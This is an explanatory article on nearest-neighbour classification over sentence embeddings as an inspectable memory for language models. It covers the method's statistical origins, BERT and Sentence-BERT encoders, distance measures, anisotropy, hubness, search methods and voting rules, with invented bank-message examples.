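# Nearest-neighbour classification over sentence embeddings as an inspectable memory for language models

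## What it means to classify by looking up similar past examples

Nearest-neighbour classification labels a new item by finding the stored items most like it and giving it the label that most of them have. Two statisticians described the method in 1951 for numerical measurements. It also works on text if each text is first converted into numbers. Neural networks now do this conversion well enough that the method can match a short message to others that mean roughly the same thing. The method appeals to people who need a reason for each label, because anyone can read the stored texts that produced it.

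Suppose that a bank sorts the messages its customers send. A new one arrives: "I was charged twice for one coffee." The bank keeps old messages on file, each with a label that a clerk gave it. In this invented example, the five closest to the new message are:

| Stored message | Label | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The petrol station billed my card two times | duplicate charge | 0.19 |
| Why do I see the same payment twice? | duplicate charge | 0.22 |
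| The café took my money but the till said it failed | failed payment | 0.31 |
| Two identical amounts left my account today | duplicate charge | 0.33 |
| I don't recognise a payment to a coffee shop | unknown payment | 0.36 |

Three of the five retrieved messages are labelled "duplicate charge", so the new message gets that label too. A clerk who doubts the result can read the five messages and may notice that two of them were probably retrieved only because they are about paying at a café.

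The distances depend on an *encoder*, a pretrained neural network that turns a text into an *embedding*. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred of them, and the encoder arranges these lists so that texts it treats alike lie close together. One common measure of closeness is ordinary straight-line distance, which for two embeddings a and b of n numbers is

d(a, b) = √((a₁ − b₁)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²)

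The *memory* is the bank's file, which stores each embedding with its original text and label. The *neighbours* are the *k* entries closest to the new message, and here *k* is five. A *majority vote* picks the most common label among them, and the *label consensus* is the share of neighbours with that label, here three in five. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, define the rule the same way for two labels and an odd *k*. They use the term "data perspective" for treating the neighbours as the explanation of the label, a practice they later criticise.

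The procedure doesn't train anything on the bank's labels, so a clerk could add a new category by storing a few messages under a new name.

### BERT, language models and perplexity

Much of the early research on such memories used BERT, an encoder that Google introduced in 2018. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) pretrained it on about 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, without human labels. They split the text into tokens (words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 30,000) and picked 15% of the positions at random. The network had to predict the original token at each of these positions from the text on both sides. In "the customer asked the bank to ___ the second payment", good guesses would be "refund" or "cancel", and a network that reliably makes such guesses must have learned a good deal about which words and situations go together.

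The blank used in training never appears in the text that people later feed to the model. To reduce this mismatch, Devlin and colleagues put the blank at only 80% of the chosen positions, put a random token at 10%, and left the remaining 10% unchanged. They also trained the network to judge whether one passage followed another in the source. The smaller of their two main models has 110 million parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training sets) and represents each token by 768 numbers. The larger has 340 million parameters and uses 1,024 numbers per token.

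BERT produces one vector per token, but the bank needs one vector per message. BERT places a special marker before every text, and Devlin and colleagues used the marker's vector to represent the whole text when they trained the model further on labelled tasks. They warn in a footnote that without such further training this vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence, so storing it for each message using BERT as released makes a poor memory.

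A *language model* is a model that assigns probabilities to text. The usual kind works from left to right: given the words so far, it estimates how likely each word in its vocabulary is to come next. BERT fills in blanks instead, and so goes by the name of a masked language model. The standard score for the left-to-right kind is *perplexity*, which measures how badly the model predicts text that it did not see in training. For N words, where the model gave probability pₜ to the word that actually came at position t,

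perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pₜ)

If a model gives three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. If the model gives even one of the words a probability of zero, the perplexity is infinite, however well it predicted the rest.

### One vector per sentence, or one vector per word

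People use the phrase "pretrained embeddings" for two rather different things, and confusing them makes the literature hard to follow. The bank stores *sentence embeddings*, one vector for each whole message, with a category as the label. The alternative is to store *context embeddings*, one vector for the text around a single word position, with the word that filled the position as the label. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, did this with the next word, and Kassner and Schütze (2020), in *BERT-kNN*, with a missing word. Here is what each arrangement would store from one sentence:

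| Arrangement | Text behind the vector | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence embedding | The refund will arrive on Friday | refund status |
| Context embedding, next word | The refund will arrive on | Friday |
| Context embedding, missing word | The ___ will arrive on Friday | refund |

A memory of context embeddings, usually called a *datastore*, uses the same classifier as the bank's memory, but it predicts words instead of sorting messages. Given the new context "Your parcel will come on", the classifier finds the five nearest stored contexts, and each votes for the word that followed it. If those words were Friday, Friday, Monday, Friday and Tuesday, Friday wins with a label consensus of three in five. The only formal change is in the set of classes, which grows from a handful of categories to the entire vocabulary. The shares of the vote also give a probability for each word: 0.6 for Friday,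 0.2 for Monday, 0.2 for Tuesday and zero for everything else. Those zeros would ruin a perplexity score, as the formula above shows. Khandelwal and colleagues and Kassner and Schütze both mix the neighbours' prediction with the model's own, which removes the zero for any word to which the model itself gives some probability.

Somebody has to be paid to label sentences, whereas the next words are already in the text. A datastore of next words therefore grows to roughly one entry per word of the collection, while a memory of sentences has one entry per sentence. A sentence label such as "duplicate charge" is a clerk's judgement about a message, which a colleague could dispute, but a next word such as "Friday" is only what somebody wrote. If earlier parcels came on a Friday, that is weak evidence about when this one will come.

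### Knowledge in the weights and knowledge in a list

A language model also remembers things without any stored cases. BERT can often complete a sentence about a well-known city because training has adjusted its weights to make the right word likely. What a model has absorbed into its weights is called *parametric memory*, and nobody can look up single items in it. Khandelwal and colleagues contrast memorising patterns explicitly, in a datastore, with memorising them implicitly, in the parameters.

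The bank can print its memory and count how many messages carry each label, but it can examine what a model's weights hold about past customers only by questioning the model and looking at its answers. To add a case to the memory, a clerk runs one message through the encoder and appends a row. Adding the case to the weights requires further training, which may also change the model's answers to other messages. Kassner and Schütze gave BERT access to facts from Wikipedia pages created in 2020, after its training, by adding the text to the datastore without changing the weights. A clerk can also remove a case from the memory by deleting its row, which then takes no part in later votes, but the weights have no such row to delete.

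The last difference is that a memory of labelled examples lets a user inspect the retrieved cases behind a label. Caporusso, Purver and Pollak (2025), in *A Computational Framework to Identify Self-Aspects in Text*, compare methods for labelling how people write about themselves, for instance about their bodies or their sense of being in control. They want labels that a clinician can trace to verified examples. They argue that a generative language model does this badly because, even after further training on their own data, nobody could tell whether an answer came from that data or from the huge collections used in pretraining. Their paper is a research proposal, so this is an argument about design, and they concede that the embedding step is not inherently interpretable.

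The encoder is itself a parametric memory. Anyone can read a nearest-neighbour classifier's list of labels, but which texts it treats as alike depends on millions of encoder weights that nobody can interpret by reading them. The encoder also limits what deletion achieves. If a bank had trained its encoder on a customer's message and later deleted its row from the list, the message would lose its vote but might still influence the distances between other texts.

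### Where the method comes from

The vote began as an answer to a problem in statistics. In *Discriminatory Analysis*, a report for the US Air Force School of Aviation Medicine, Fix and Hodges (1951) considered how to decide which of two populations, F or G, an observation z comes from. If one knows how densely each population is concentrated around z, written f(z) and g(z), the best procedure is to choose F when the ratio f(z)/g(z) exceeds some threshold c. When these densities were unknown, statisticians usually assumed bell-shaped distributions and estimated their parameters from samples. Fix and Hodges worried that this could give very bad results where the assumption was false, and asked what one could do with almost no assumptions about shape.

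Their idea was to estimate the densities by counting. Given m sample points from F and n from G, draw a small region around z and see what share of each sample falls inside. The trouble is the size of the region: too small and it catches hardly any points, too large and it no longer describes the surroundings of z. So they let the data set the size. Choose a number k, and expand the region until it holds k points from the two samples together. If M of these come from F, N come from G, and the region has volume V, the density estimates are M/(mV) and N/(nV). The volume cancels when one compares them, and the rule becomes

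choose F if M/m > c · N/n

With samples of equal size and c = 1, this is a majority vote among the k nearest points. Fix and Hodges proved that, for continuous densities, the rule's error rates approach those of the procedure that uses the exact f and g, provided that k grows without limit as the samples grow but shrinks towards zero as a fraction of each sample. The proof applies only in the limit of unlimited data, and for samples of moderate size they had only experiments under way. In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart added a bound on the error of the rule that uses a single neighbour.

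Linguists and computer scientists took up the method for language in the 1990s, calling it memory-based language processing. Daelemans and van den Bosch (2009), in *Memory-Based Learning in Natural Language Processing*, describe it as storing solved examples and reasoning by similarity to them, and in a handbook chapter they trace it directly to Fix and Hodges and to Cover and Hart. One early system, *MBT* from 1996, labelled each word in a sentence with its part of speech by finding similar words in similar surroundings. It stored one entry per word position, long before anyone stored context embeddings. Learning, in this tradition, means putting examples into memory "without abstraction, selection, or restructuring", including exceptional ones. *Forgetting Exceptions is Harmful in Language Learning*, from 1998, reports that keeping exceptional examples could improve accuracy on new text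 in four language tasks. These systems had no learned encoder and compared cases on features that people had chosen. Khandelwal and colleagues credit learned representations with making similarity much more effective.

Case-based reasoning is a more ambitious tradition that developed alongside this one. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) defines it as solving a new problem by remembering a similar earlier situation and reusing what one knows about it. The paper's first example is a physician who sees a patient, remembers a similar one from two weeks before, and starts from the earlier patient's diagnosis and treatment. The field grew out of Roger Schank's work on human memory, and its first system, CYRUS, answered questions about US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance's travels and meetings. A later system, HYPO, retrieved legal precedents and used them to build arguments for both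 sides of a dispute, without taking a vote on who should win.

The bank's classifier resembles these systems but is simpler. Aamodt and Plaza describe a typical case as having rich content and internal structure, and they don't count a list of feature values with a class attached as one. A typical case-based method also adapts the old solution to fit the new problem, often using general background knowledge, whereas a nearest-neighbour vote only copies a label. Aamodt and Plaza place such methods under "instance-based reasoning" and observe that they need a relatively large number of examples to make up for the missing background knowledge. A pretrained encoder arguably supplies some of that knowledge through its distances, but it doesn't adapt old solutions to new problems.

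### Why similarity might be the easier problem

Khandelwal and colleagues divide a left-to-right language model's work into two parts, turning the preceding text into a vector and using that vector to predict the next word. They hypothesise that the first part may be easier than the second. For example, an English speaker can tell that "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote" call for the same continuations without being able to name any of his novels. If encoders are likewise better at matching similar texts than at predicting what follows, it makes sense to use them to find a similar stored example and take the answer recorded with it.

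The same applies to the bank. Recognising that two customers are both complaining of a double payment takes no knowledge of how the bank divides up its categories; the memory supplies that knowledge. But the similarity has to be relevant. Aamodt and Plaza assume that the physician remembered the earlier patient because of important symptoms and not, say, hair colour. The two café messages in the bank's table show a mild form of this problem. If the encoder had given more weight to the café than to the double payment, the same vote over the same file could have produced the wrong label.

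## Building the memory: what to store, which encoder, which distance

The bank builds its memory from old messages in five steps. It collects messages that clerks have already labelled, runs each one through the encoder, scales the vector to length one, stores the vector in a row with its text and label, and builds an index, which a computer searches to find the closest rows. It encodes and scales each new message the same way before searching. In *Task-Specific Embeddings for Ante-Hoc Explainable Text Classification*, Halder, Krapac and colleagues (2022) follow these steps for questions, reviews and news articles, then take a majority vote.

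The encoder is the most important choice. Changing it is tedious because distances between vectors from different encoders are meaningless, so everything in the memory has to be encoded again.

### From token vectors to one sentence vector

*Pooling* combines BERT's token vectors into one vector for the whole message. The simplest method takes the vector of the opening marker. Another averages the token vectors position by position, so that (1, 4), (3, 0) and (2, 2) become (2, 2). A third keeps the largest value in each position, which here gives (3, 4). A fourth adds a phrase such as "This message is about ___" and takes BERT's vector at the blank, much as Kassner and Schütze did to represent the context of a missing word.

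With BERT as released, the first two options work badly. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, tested them on seven collections of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. They ranked the pairs by how close their vectors were and measured how well this ranking agreed with the human one, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The averages were:

| Sentence vector | Agreement with human ratings |
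|---|---|
| BERT, opening marker | 29.2 |
| BERT, average over tokens | 54.8 |
| GloVe, average over words | 61.3 |
| Sentence-BERT, base size | 74.9 |

Averaged GloVe vectors beat averaged BERT vectors, even though GloVe, a method from 2014, gives each word the same vector in every sentence. This is probably because BERT was not pretrained to place similar sentences close together. Its pretraining shaped each token's vector for predicting that token, so an average of these vectors carries a lot of information that has little to do with the sentence's meaning.

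### Training on pairs of sentences

Sentence-BERT, the last row of the table, is BERT with some further training. Reimers and Gurevych ran two copies of the network with identical weights, gave each copy one sentence of a pair, and averaged each copy's token vectors to get the sentence vectors u and v. A small classifier took u, v and the differences |u − v| as input and predicted whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. They trained it on about a million pairs that people had labelled this way. Training to reduce the classifier's errors also adjusted BERT's own weights, so that u and v came to contain the information needed for the comparison. The training took less than 20 minutes, and the classifier was not needed afterwards.

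They also describe a more direct objective that uses three sentences: an anchor a, a sentence p that should be close to it and a sentence n that should not. Training then minimises

max(‖a − p‖ − ‖a − n‖ + 1, 0)

which reaches zero once p is closer to the anchor than n by a margin of at least 1.

Encoding each sentence separately also makes the search much faster. BERT was usually given both texts together to compare them, so finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes about 50 million runs of the network, or 65 hours on the graphics processor that Reimers and Gurevych used. Sentence-BERT needed one run per sentence, which took about 5 seconds in all, plus a hundredth of a second to compare the vectors.

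This saving comes with lower accuracy on harder material. When Reimers and Gurevych tested how well models judge the similarity of arguments on a controversial topic absent from training, Sentence-BERT scored about 7 points below a BERT that read both arguments together. A network that reads two texts together can match them word by word, whereas an embedding, like every row of the bank's memory, is fixed before anyone knows what it will be compared with.

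### Encoders built on large language models

Later encoders were also trained on pairs, but on far more of them. *HypRAG* (2026) describes training on about 235 million pairs of related texts in batches of 16,384. This *contrastive* training moves each text's embedding closer to its partner's and away from those of the other texts' partners in the batch. It needs no human judgement beyond the pairing, which often already exists, for example between a question and its answer on a website.

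Many of these encoders now start from a large language model instead of BERT, as El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee note in *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026). *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025) describes one such family, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In a left-to-right model, each token's vector depends only on that token and the text before it, so a marker at the start would contain no information about the message. The Qwen3 encoders therefore append a marker at the end and use its last-layer vector as the embedding.

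They also accept an instruction along with the text, which tells them what counts as similar. A bank could write "Identify the problem with the payment" or "Identify the customer's mood" and should get different neighbours for the same message, though it would have to check on its own data how much the instruction changes the neighbours.

The largest Qwen3 encoder produces 4,096 numbers per text, over five times as many as the smaller BERT. A larger encoder may not improve a plain vote much. In the comparison by El Assadi and colleagues, an encoder with 212 million parameters came within about a point of the best one on nearest-neighbour classification.

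### Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance

The straight-line distance from the bank's example, also called Euclidean distance, has one common rival. *Cosine similarity* measures the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ = √(a₁² + … + aₙ²) is the length of a. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It ignores length, which can be an advantage. Lopez Fune (2026) points out in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* that the length of an embedding may reflect things unrelated to meaning, such as word frequency.

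The two measures can disagree. Take a new message at (1, 0) and stored messages at (3, 0) and (1, 1). By Euclidean distance the second is closer, at 1 against 2. By cosine the first is closer, at 1 against 0.71. Scaling all vectors to length one removes the conflict. The first stored message moves to (1, 0) and now has distance 0, while the second moves to (0.71, 0.71) and has distance 0.77. The reason is a short piece of algebra. Writing a·b for the sum on top of the cosine formula,

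‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2(a·b)

and when both lengths are 1 the right-hand side is

2 − 2cos(a, b)

A higher cosine therefore always means a smaller distance, so the neighbours come in the same order under both measures. If the distances in the bank's table came from vectors of length one, the closest message, at a distance of 0.19, would have a cosine of 0.98, and the fifth, at 0.36, would have a cosine of 0.94.

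With a good encoder, it's hardly worth trying measures other than cosine. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested nineteen measures on nineteen encoders, scoring each measure by how well it ranked pairs of sentences. On the ten encoders that spread their vectors out evenly, cosine scored 0.602 and the best alternative beat it by 0.001 on average. The other nine spread their vectors unevenly, which made the choice of measure matter more.

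### Same topic, opposite label

A more serious problem is that an encoder may group texts by something other than the label. Suppose the bank wants to sort messages into praise and complaint, and uses an imaginary encoder that gives each message three numbers: how much it is about the app, how much it is about the branch, and how pleased the customer is. The squares of these numbers add up to one, so if s is the square of the mood number, the squares of the two topic numbers add up to 1 − s. The cosine between a new message and a stored one is 1 − 2s if they have the same topic but opposite moods, s if they have different topics but the same mood, and −s if they differ in both.

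The new message is "The new app is brilliant". The memory holds three others:

| Stored message | Label | Cosine if s = 0.1 | Cosine if s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new app is hopeless | complaint | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| The branch staff were lovely | praise | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| The branch staff were rude | complaint | −0.1 | −0.9 |

When mood gets a tenth of the budget, the nearest neighbour is the complaint about the app, so a vote with *k* = 1 gives the wrong label. If mood's share is *s*, the wrong neighbour is nearest whenever 1 − 2*s* > *s*, that is, whenever *s* is less than a third. The vote fails in this example even though the encoder represents mood, because topic counts for more.

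Real encoders make similar mistakes. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about funding that "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original under SONAR, a sentence encoder from Meta. Negating one of the sentences gave 0.98, so the negation was closer than the paraphrase. This is a single example, and a one-word change in a long sentence is about the hardest case. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes such mistakes partly to the usual definition of similarity, which is based mainly on shared topic and doesn't account for the difference between "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white".

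A general-purpose encoder can also give low similarity to texts that share a label. Halder and colleagues give two questions, one asking which of the Great Lakes lies entirely within the United States and one asking which arch is visible from the Place de la Concorde. Both are labelled as asking for a location, but their cosine similarity was only 0.28.

How much this matters depends on the labels. An encoder that groups sentences by topic works well for the bank's original categories, since "duplicate charge" is more or less a topic, but much less well for separating praise from complaint.

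### Training the encoder on the labels

The direct remedy is to train the encoder until texts with the same label lie close together. Halder and colleagues did this with BERT. For each labelled text they picked at random one text with the same label and one with a different label. They then adjusted the weights to bring the cosine of the first pair towards 1 and that of the second towards 0, drawing fresh pairs on each of 20 passes through the data. After that they stored the vectors and voted as usual. They compared the vote with an ordinary BERT classifier trained on the same labels, and with a classifier trained on top of a general-purpose Sentence-BERT whose weights stayed fixed. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

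| Dataset and task | Vote, label-trained encoder | Ordinary BERT classifier | Classifier on fixed Sentence-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-6, type of question | 97.1 | 96.3 | 82.9 |
| TREC-50, finer types | 89.8 | 90.1 | 71.2 |
| IMDB, sentiment of film reviews | 93.1 | 92.9 | 87.2 |
| Yelp, stars out of five | 69.2 | 69.7 | 58.3 |
| AG News, topic | 93.7 | 93.6 | 88.9 |
| DBpedia, topic | 99.3 | 99.2 | 97.9 |

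The nearest-neighbour vote is about as accurate as the ordinary classifier, so using readable neighbours sacrifices almost no accuracy. The fixed encoder does worst on question types and star ratings, where the label depends little on topic, and loses least on DBpedia, where the label is a topic. This fits the account above, but the last column doesn't test it cleanly, because a trained classifier, unlike a nearest-neighbour vote, can pick out useful directions in the vectors. Encoders have also improved since 2022. The best one in the 2026 comparison by El Assadi and colleagues averaged about 91% over eight classification tasks, some of them on sentiment, without this kind of training on the user's own labels.

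An encoder trained on one set of labels seems to remain fairly accurate when the labels change. Halder and colleagues hid the "World" category of AG News during training, then added its articles to the memory. Accuracy over all four categories was 91.7%, against 93.6% for an encoder trained on all of them. An encoder trained on only the six coarse question types reached 84.6% when the vote used the fifty finer ones.

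Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *KNN-BERT*, use a more elaborate method. For a text with vector q and another with the same label and vector p, their loss is

−ln [ exp(q·p/τ) / (exp(q·p/τ) + Σ exp(q·nᵢ/τ)) ]

where the nᵢ are vectors of texts with other labels and τ is a constant, set to 0.07. The loss is small when q is much closer to p than to any of the nᵢ. To have plenty of texts to compare with, they keep up to 32,000 vectors in a queue, and produce them with a second copy of the encoder whose weights slowly follow the first. They don't pull all texts with the same label together, only the most similar ones and the least similar ones. The most similar keep each cluster tight, and the least similar are the strays most likely to end up among the wrong neighbours.

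This beat ordinary BERT on seven tasks, but by less than half a point on five of them. The large gain, from 65.3% to 72.6%, came on RTE, a small dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. The method seems to help when labels are scarce: with only 100 labelled film reviews, accuracy rose from 73.4% to 79.6%. These figures come from combining the neighbours' vote with an ordinary classifier, so the gains can't be attributed to the vote alone. Li and colleagues also tested the vote alone against programs that swap words in a review until the classifier gets it wrong. Under one such attack, the vote was 52.7% accurate and BERT was 24.7% accurate, while on unaltered reviews the two were about equal.

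Both methods need a graphics processor, enough labels to train on and some tuning of settings. On RTE, accuracy ranged from 66.4% to 75.7% depending on how many similar and dissimilar texts Li and colleagues pulled together in training. Training the encoder also makes the memory harder to correct, because a wrong label it has trained on can go on affecting the distances after a clerk has fixed the row, as can a message after it is deleted.

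### Vectors in a narrow cone

Some encoders place all their vectors in nearly the same direction, a problem called *anisotropy*, so that any two texts look alike. Averaging the cosines of random pairs of texts reveals it. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) did this for three versions of its data. Sentence-BERT averaged between 0.28 and 0.50. DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, averaged 0.93 to 0.97 when the vectors came from pooling over all tokens without further training, and 0.99 when they came from the opening marker. A cosine of 0.95 is therefore a strong match under Sentence-BERT but about average under DeBERTa with pooling, so a clerk can't judge the number without knowing the encoder's average.

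A high average cosine between texts does no harm in itself, because the vote uses only the order of the neighbours. But a few of the numbers in each vector often vary far more than the rest, and these determine the order. In GPT-2, an early language model, Parupudi found 41% of all variance in one of 768 numbers, and an average cosine of 0.996 between random sentences. On raw vectors, that number accounts for 41% of the average squared distance between two texts. Parupudi counts an encoder as crowded if its most variable number holds more than 1% of the variance. This criterion was a better predictor than the average cosine of how much other measures could improve on cosine.

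The best remedy for crowding is an encoder with contrastive training, which usually spreads the vectors out. It's still worth measuring the spread, because E5-Mistral was crowded despite its contrastive training, while multilingual BERT, which had no such training, was not. Failing that, one can remove the ten directions in which the vectors vary most. On the nine crowded encoders, this raised cosine's score from 0.324 to 0.417, still well below the other encoders' 0.602. Removing ten random directions made little difference. On well-spread encoders, removing the leading directions slightly lowered the score, because there those directions carry meaning.

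Evenness is not worth pursuing for its own sake. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) cites findings that more even spacing helps some tasks and not others, and *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) describes the link between evenness and performance as complex, with no established causal explanation. A bank can use labelled messages it has held back to test whether a correction helps its own vote.

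### Entries that are everyone's neighbour

Suppose we list the ten nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 stored messages. The average message appears in ten lists, but in practice a few may appear in hundreds and many in none. Messages that appear in unusually many lists are called *hubs*, and the phenomenon is called *hubness*. A hub with a wrong label can distort many votes, and a message that appears in no list adds practically nothing to the memory.

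Hubs arise because embeddings have many dimensions. For random vectors with independent numbers, Lopez Fune shows that the spread of distances, relative to their average, shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of dimensions, so it is 16 times smaller in 768 dimensions than in 3. When all distances are nearly equal, points near the middle of the cloud get onto many nearest-neighbour lists because they are slightly closer to everything. The effect is weaker in real embeddings because their numbers are not independent, but hubs are still common.

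Counting how many neighbour lists each entry appears in reveals the problem. *GICDM* (2026) does this with five neighbours per list. Fewer than 1% of entries should appear in no list, and the 1% that appear most often should appear slightly more than twice as often as average. In the least affected collection of image embeddings it examined, 10% of entries appeared in no list, and the top 1% appeared more than four times as often as average.

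Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, measured how lopsided the counts were for text. They used skewness, which is zero when counts are spread symmetrically around the average and grows when a few entries have very high counts. For four widely available Sentence-BERT encoders, skewness was between 6.6 and 11.5 on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of old internet discussions, but only around 2 on news articles and Yahoo Answers questions.

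Some of the worst hubs on 20 Newsgroups were empty posts. The collection has 268 of them, and ten of these each appeared in more than a hundred lists of ten neighbours. So the first step is to read the biggest hubs and delete any that are junk. For the remaining texts, Nielsen and Hansen recommend two corrections in sequence. The first reshapes each number in the embeddings so that its values across the collection follow a bell curve, keeping their order, and rescales the vectors to length one. The second, called *mutual proximity*, replaces the distance between two texts with an estimate of how likely each is to be the other's nearest neighbour, so that a hub no longer counts as close to a text that is far from it compared with the hub's other neighbours.

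Together, these corrections cut the error of a nearest-neighbour vote on 20 Newsgroups by 7 to 9%, for example from 31.8% to 28.9% of posts. They changed almost nothing on the other two collections. Among the encoders that Nielsen and Hansen trained themselves, the corrections lowered the error whenever skewness was above 3, so 3 is a reasonable threshold for applying them.

A hub isn't always a fault, since a message like "There is a problem with my payment" does resemble many of the messages a bank receives. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) lists eleven methods for reducing hubness and notes that researchers have paid little attention to whether it always needs reducing.

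### Exact and approximate search

A memory of this kind is small. With 10,000 messages, 768 numbers per message and 4 bytes per number, the vectors take up

10,000 × 768 × 4 = 30,720,000 bytes

or about 31 megabytes, roughly the size of a few photographs. The texts and labels add little. With the 4,096 numbers of the largest Qwen3 encoder, the figure would be 164 megabytes.

*Exact search* compares the new message with every row. For the bank, that means 7.7 million multiplications, which take an ordinary laptop a few milliseconds. Exact search is enough at this size, and at ten times this size. Halder and colleagues stored up to 650,000 texts, and classifying a new one, including encoding it, took 10 milliseconds or less on average on a data-centre graphics processor. The time depended more on the length of the text than on the number of rows.

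Comparing a new vector with every row becomes too slow when there are many millions of rows or thousands of requests per second. *Approximate search* is faster because it looks at only some of the rows, but it misses a few neighbours. One method first sorts the rows into clusters, then searches only the clusters whose centres are closest to the new vector. Another links each row to some of its neighbours and follows the links towards the new vector. Either can be combined with storing each number in fewer bits, which saves space but makes the distances slightly less accurate. *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (Martinico, Nardini and colleagues, 2026) describes all of these methods and names FAISS as the most widely adopted library for approximate search. FAISS also does exact search, so a bank can start with that and switch later. Word-level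 datastores reach the size where approximation becomes worthwhile much sooner than memories of whole messages do.

Missed neighbours matter more here than in a web search, because the neighbours are supposed to be the reason for the label. In *HypRAG*, a graph index in FAISS, run on 100,000 passages with a BERT-style encoder, found 89% of the true ten nearest neighbours, so a clerk reading ten results would on average be missing about one that belonged there. More thorough settings miss fewer neighbours but slow the search. At 100,000 rows, exact search still takes little compute and misses nothing. It also keeps deletion simple, whereas a graph index has to repair every path that ran through the deleted row.

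## Turning neighbours into a label: the choice of k and the vote

Once the search has returned the *k* closest rows, the classifier has to turn their labels into one. For a majority vote, the count for each label c is

votes(c) = Σ 1[yᵢ = c]

The sum runs over the *k* neighbours, yᵢ is the label of neighbour i, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A *weighted vote* replaces the 1 with a weight wᵢ that is larger for closer neighbours:

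score(c) = Σ wᵢ · 1[yᵢ = c]

A common choice is inverse distance, wᵢ = 1/dᵢ, so that a neighbour half as far away counts twice as much.

Suppose the bank sorts its messages into complaints and questions. In another invented example, these are the seven rows closest to a new message, with the running totals for complaint and question after each row:

| k | Label of this row | Distance | Weight | Majority vote so far | Weighted vote so far |
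|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | complaint | 0.10 | 10 | 1–0, complaint | 10–0, complaint |
| 2 | question | 0.20 | 5 | 1–1, tie | 10–5, complaint |
| 3 | question | 0.25 | 4 | 1–2, question | 10–9, complaint |
| 4 | complaint | 0.40 | 2.5 | 2–2, tie | 12.5–9, complaint |
| 5 | complaint | 0.40 | 2.5 | 3–2, complaint | 15–9, complaint |
| 6 | question | 0.50 | 2 | 3–3, tie | 15–11, complaint |
| 7 | question | 0.50 | 2 | 3–4, question | 15–13, complaint |

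The majority label changes at *k* = 3, 5 and 7, while the weighted vote gives "complaint" throughout. This stability depends heavily on the nearest message, which supplies 10 of the 15 points for "complaint". If that message were at a distance of 0.13 instead of 0.10, it would supply only 7.7 points, and "question" would win by 13 to 12.7.

Another common weight is exp(−dᵢ/τ), where τ, called the temperature, sets how fast a vote's weight shrinks with distance. In this example, complaints get 64% of the total weight with τ = 0.1 and 44% with τ = 1, so the label depends on τ. With a very small τ, only the nearest neighbour has any influence, while a very large τ makes the result a plain majority vote.

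Distances often vary less than here. In the bank's first table they ran from 0.19 to 0.36, so the closest message would count less than twice as much as the fifth. This may be why *The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) found weighted and unweighted votes almost equally accurate on six text datasets.

Inverse-distance weighting fails when the memory holds the exact text of the new message, because the distance is zero. The usual fix is to add a small constant to every distance. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026), which works on images, adds 0.00001, and *Algorithm Selection with Zero Domain Knowledge via Text Embeddings* (2026) adds a constant a thousand times smaller. With either constant, an exact match gets a weight of at least 100,000, so a single mislabelled copy outvotes any realistic number of close paraphrases.

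### Ties

Every even *k* in the table produces a tie. An odd *k* prevents ties when there are two labels, but not always when there are more, since five neighbours can split two, two and one. One remedy is to drop the farthest neighbour and count again, which at *k* = 4 gives "question". Another is to compare the tied labels by inverse distance, which gives "complaint". Neither is more correct, so the bank should choose a rule in advance. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, simply favour one of the two labels. A bank could do this deliberately, by favouring the label that would be more harmful to miss.

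Rows can also tie for the last place among the neighbours. At *k* = 4, the two messages at 0.40 are tied for one place, but both are complaints, so the choice doesn't affect the vote. Chen and Shah break ties by giving each row a random number and choosing the row with the lower one. If the bank stores that number in the row, the same message always gets the same neighbours, which matters if a clerk checks the result later.

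Identical texts always tie, because they are equally distant from any query. *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) shows that, with unlimited data, letting all rows tied for nearest vote does at least as well as picking one of them. Suppose many customers have sent "Where is my card?" and clerks labelled two thirds of these messages as questions and the rest as complaints. If clerks go on labelling this message in the same proportions, the label of a single copy is wrong 2 × ⅔ × ⅓, or 44%, of the time, while the majority label is wrong 33% of the time.

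### Why more neighbours help, and when they stop helping

Suppose that each neighbour has the right label with probability 0.7, independently of the others. One neighbour is then right 70% of the time. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

A majority vote among five neighbours is right 83.7% of the time. Individual mistakes, such as a clerical error, matter less as *k* grows because several must occur together to change the result.

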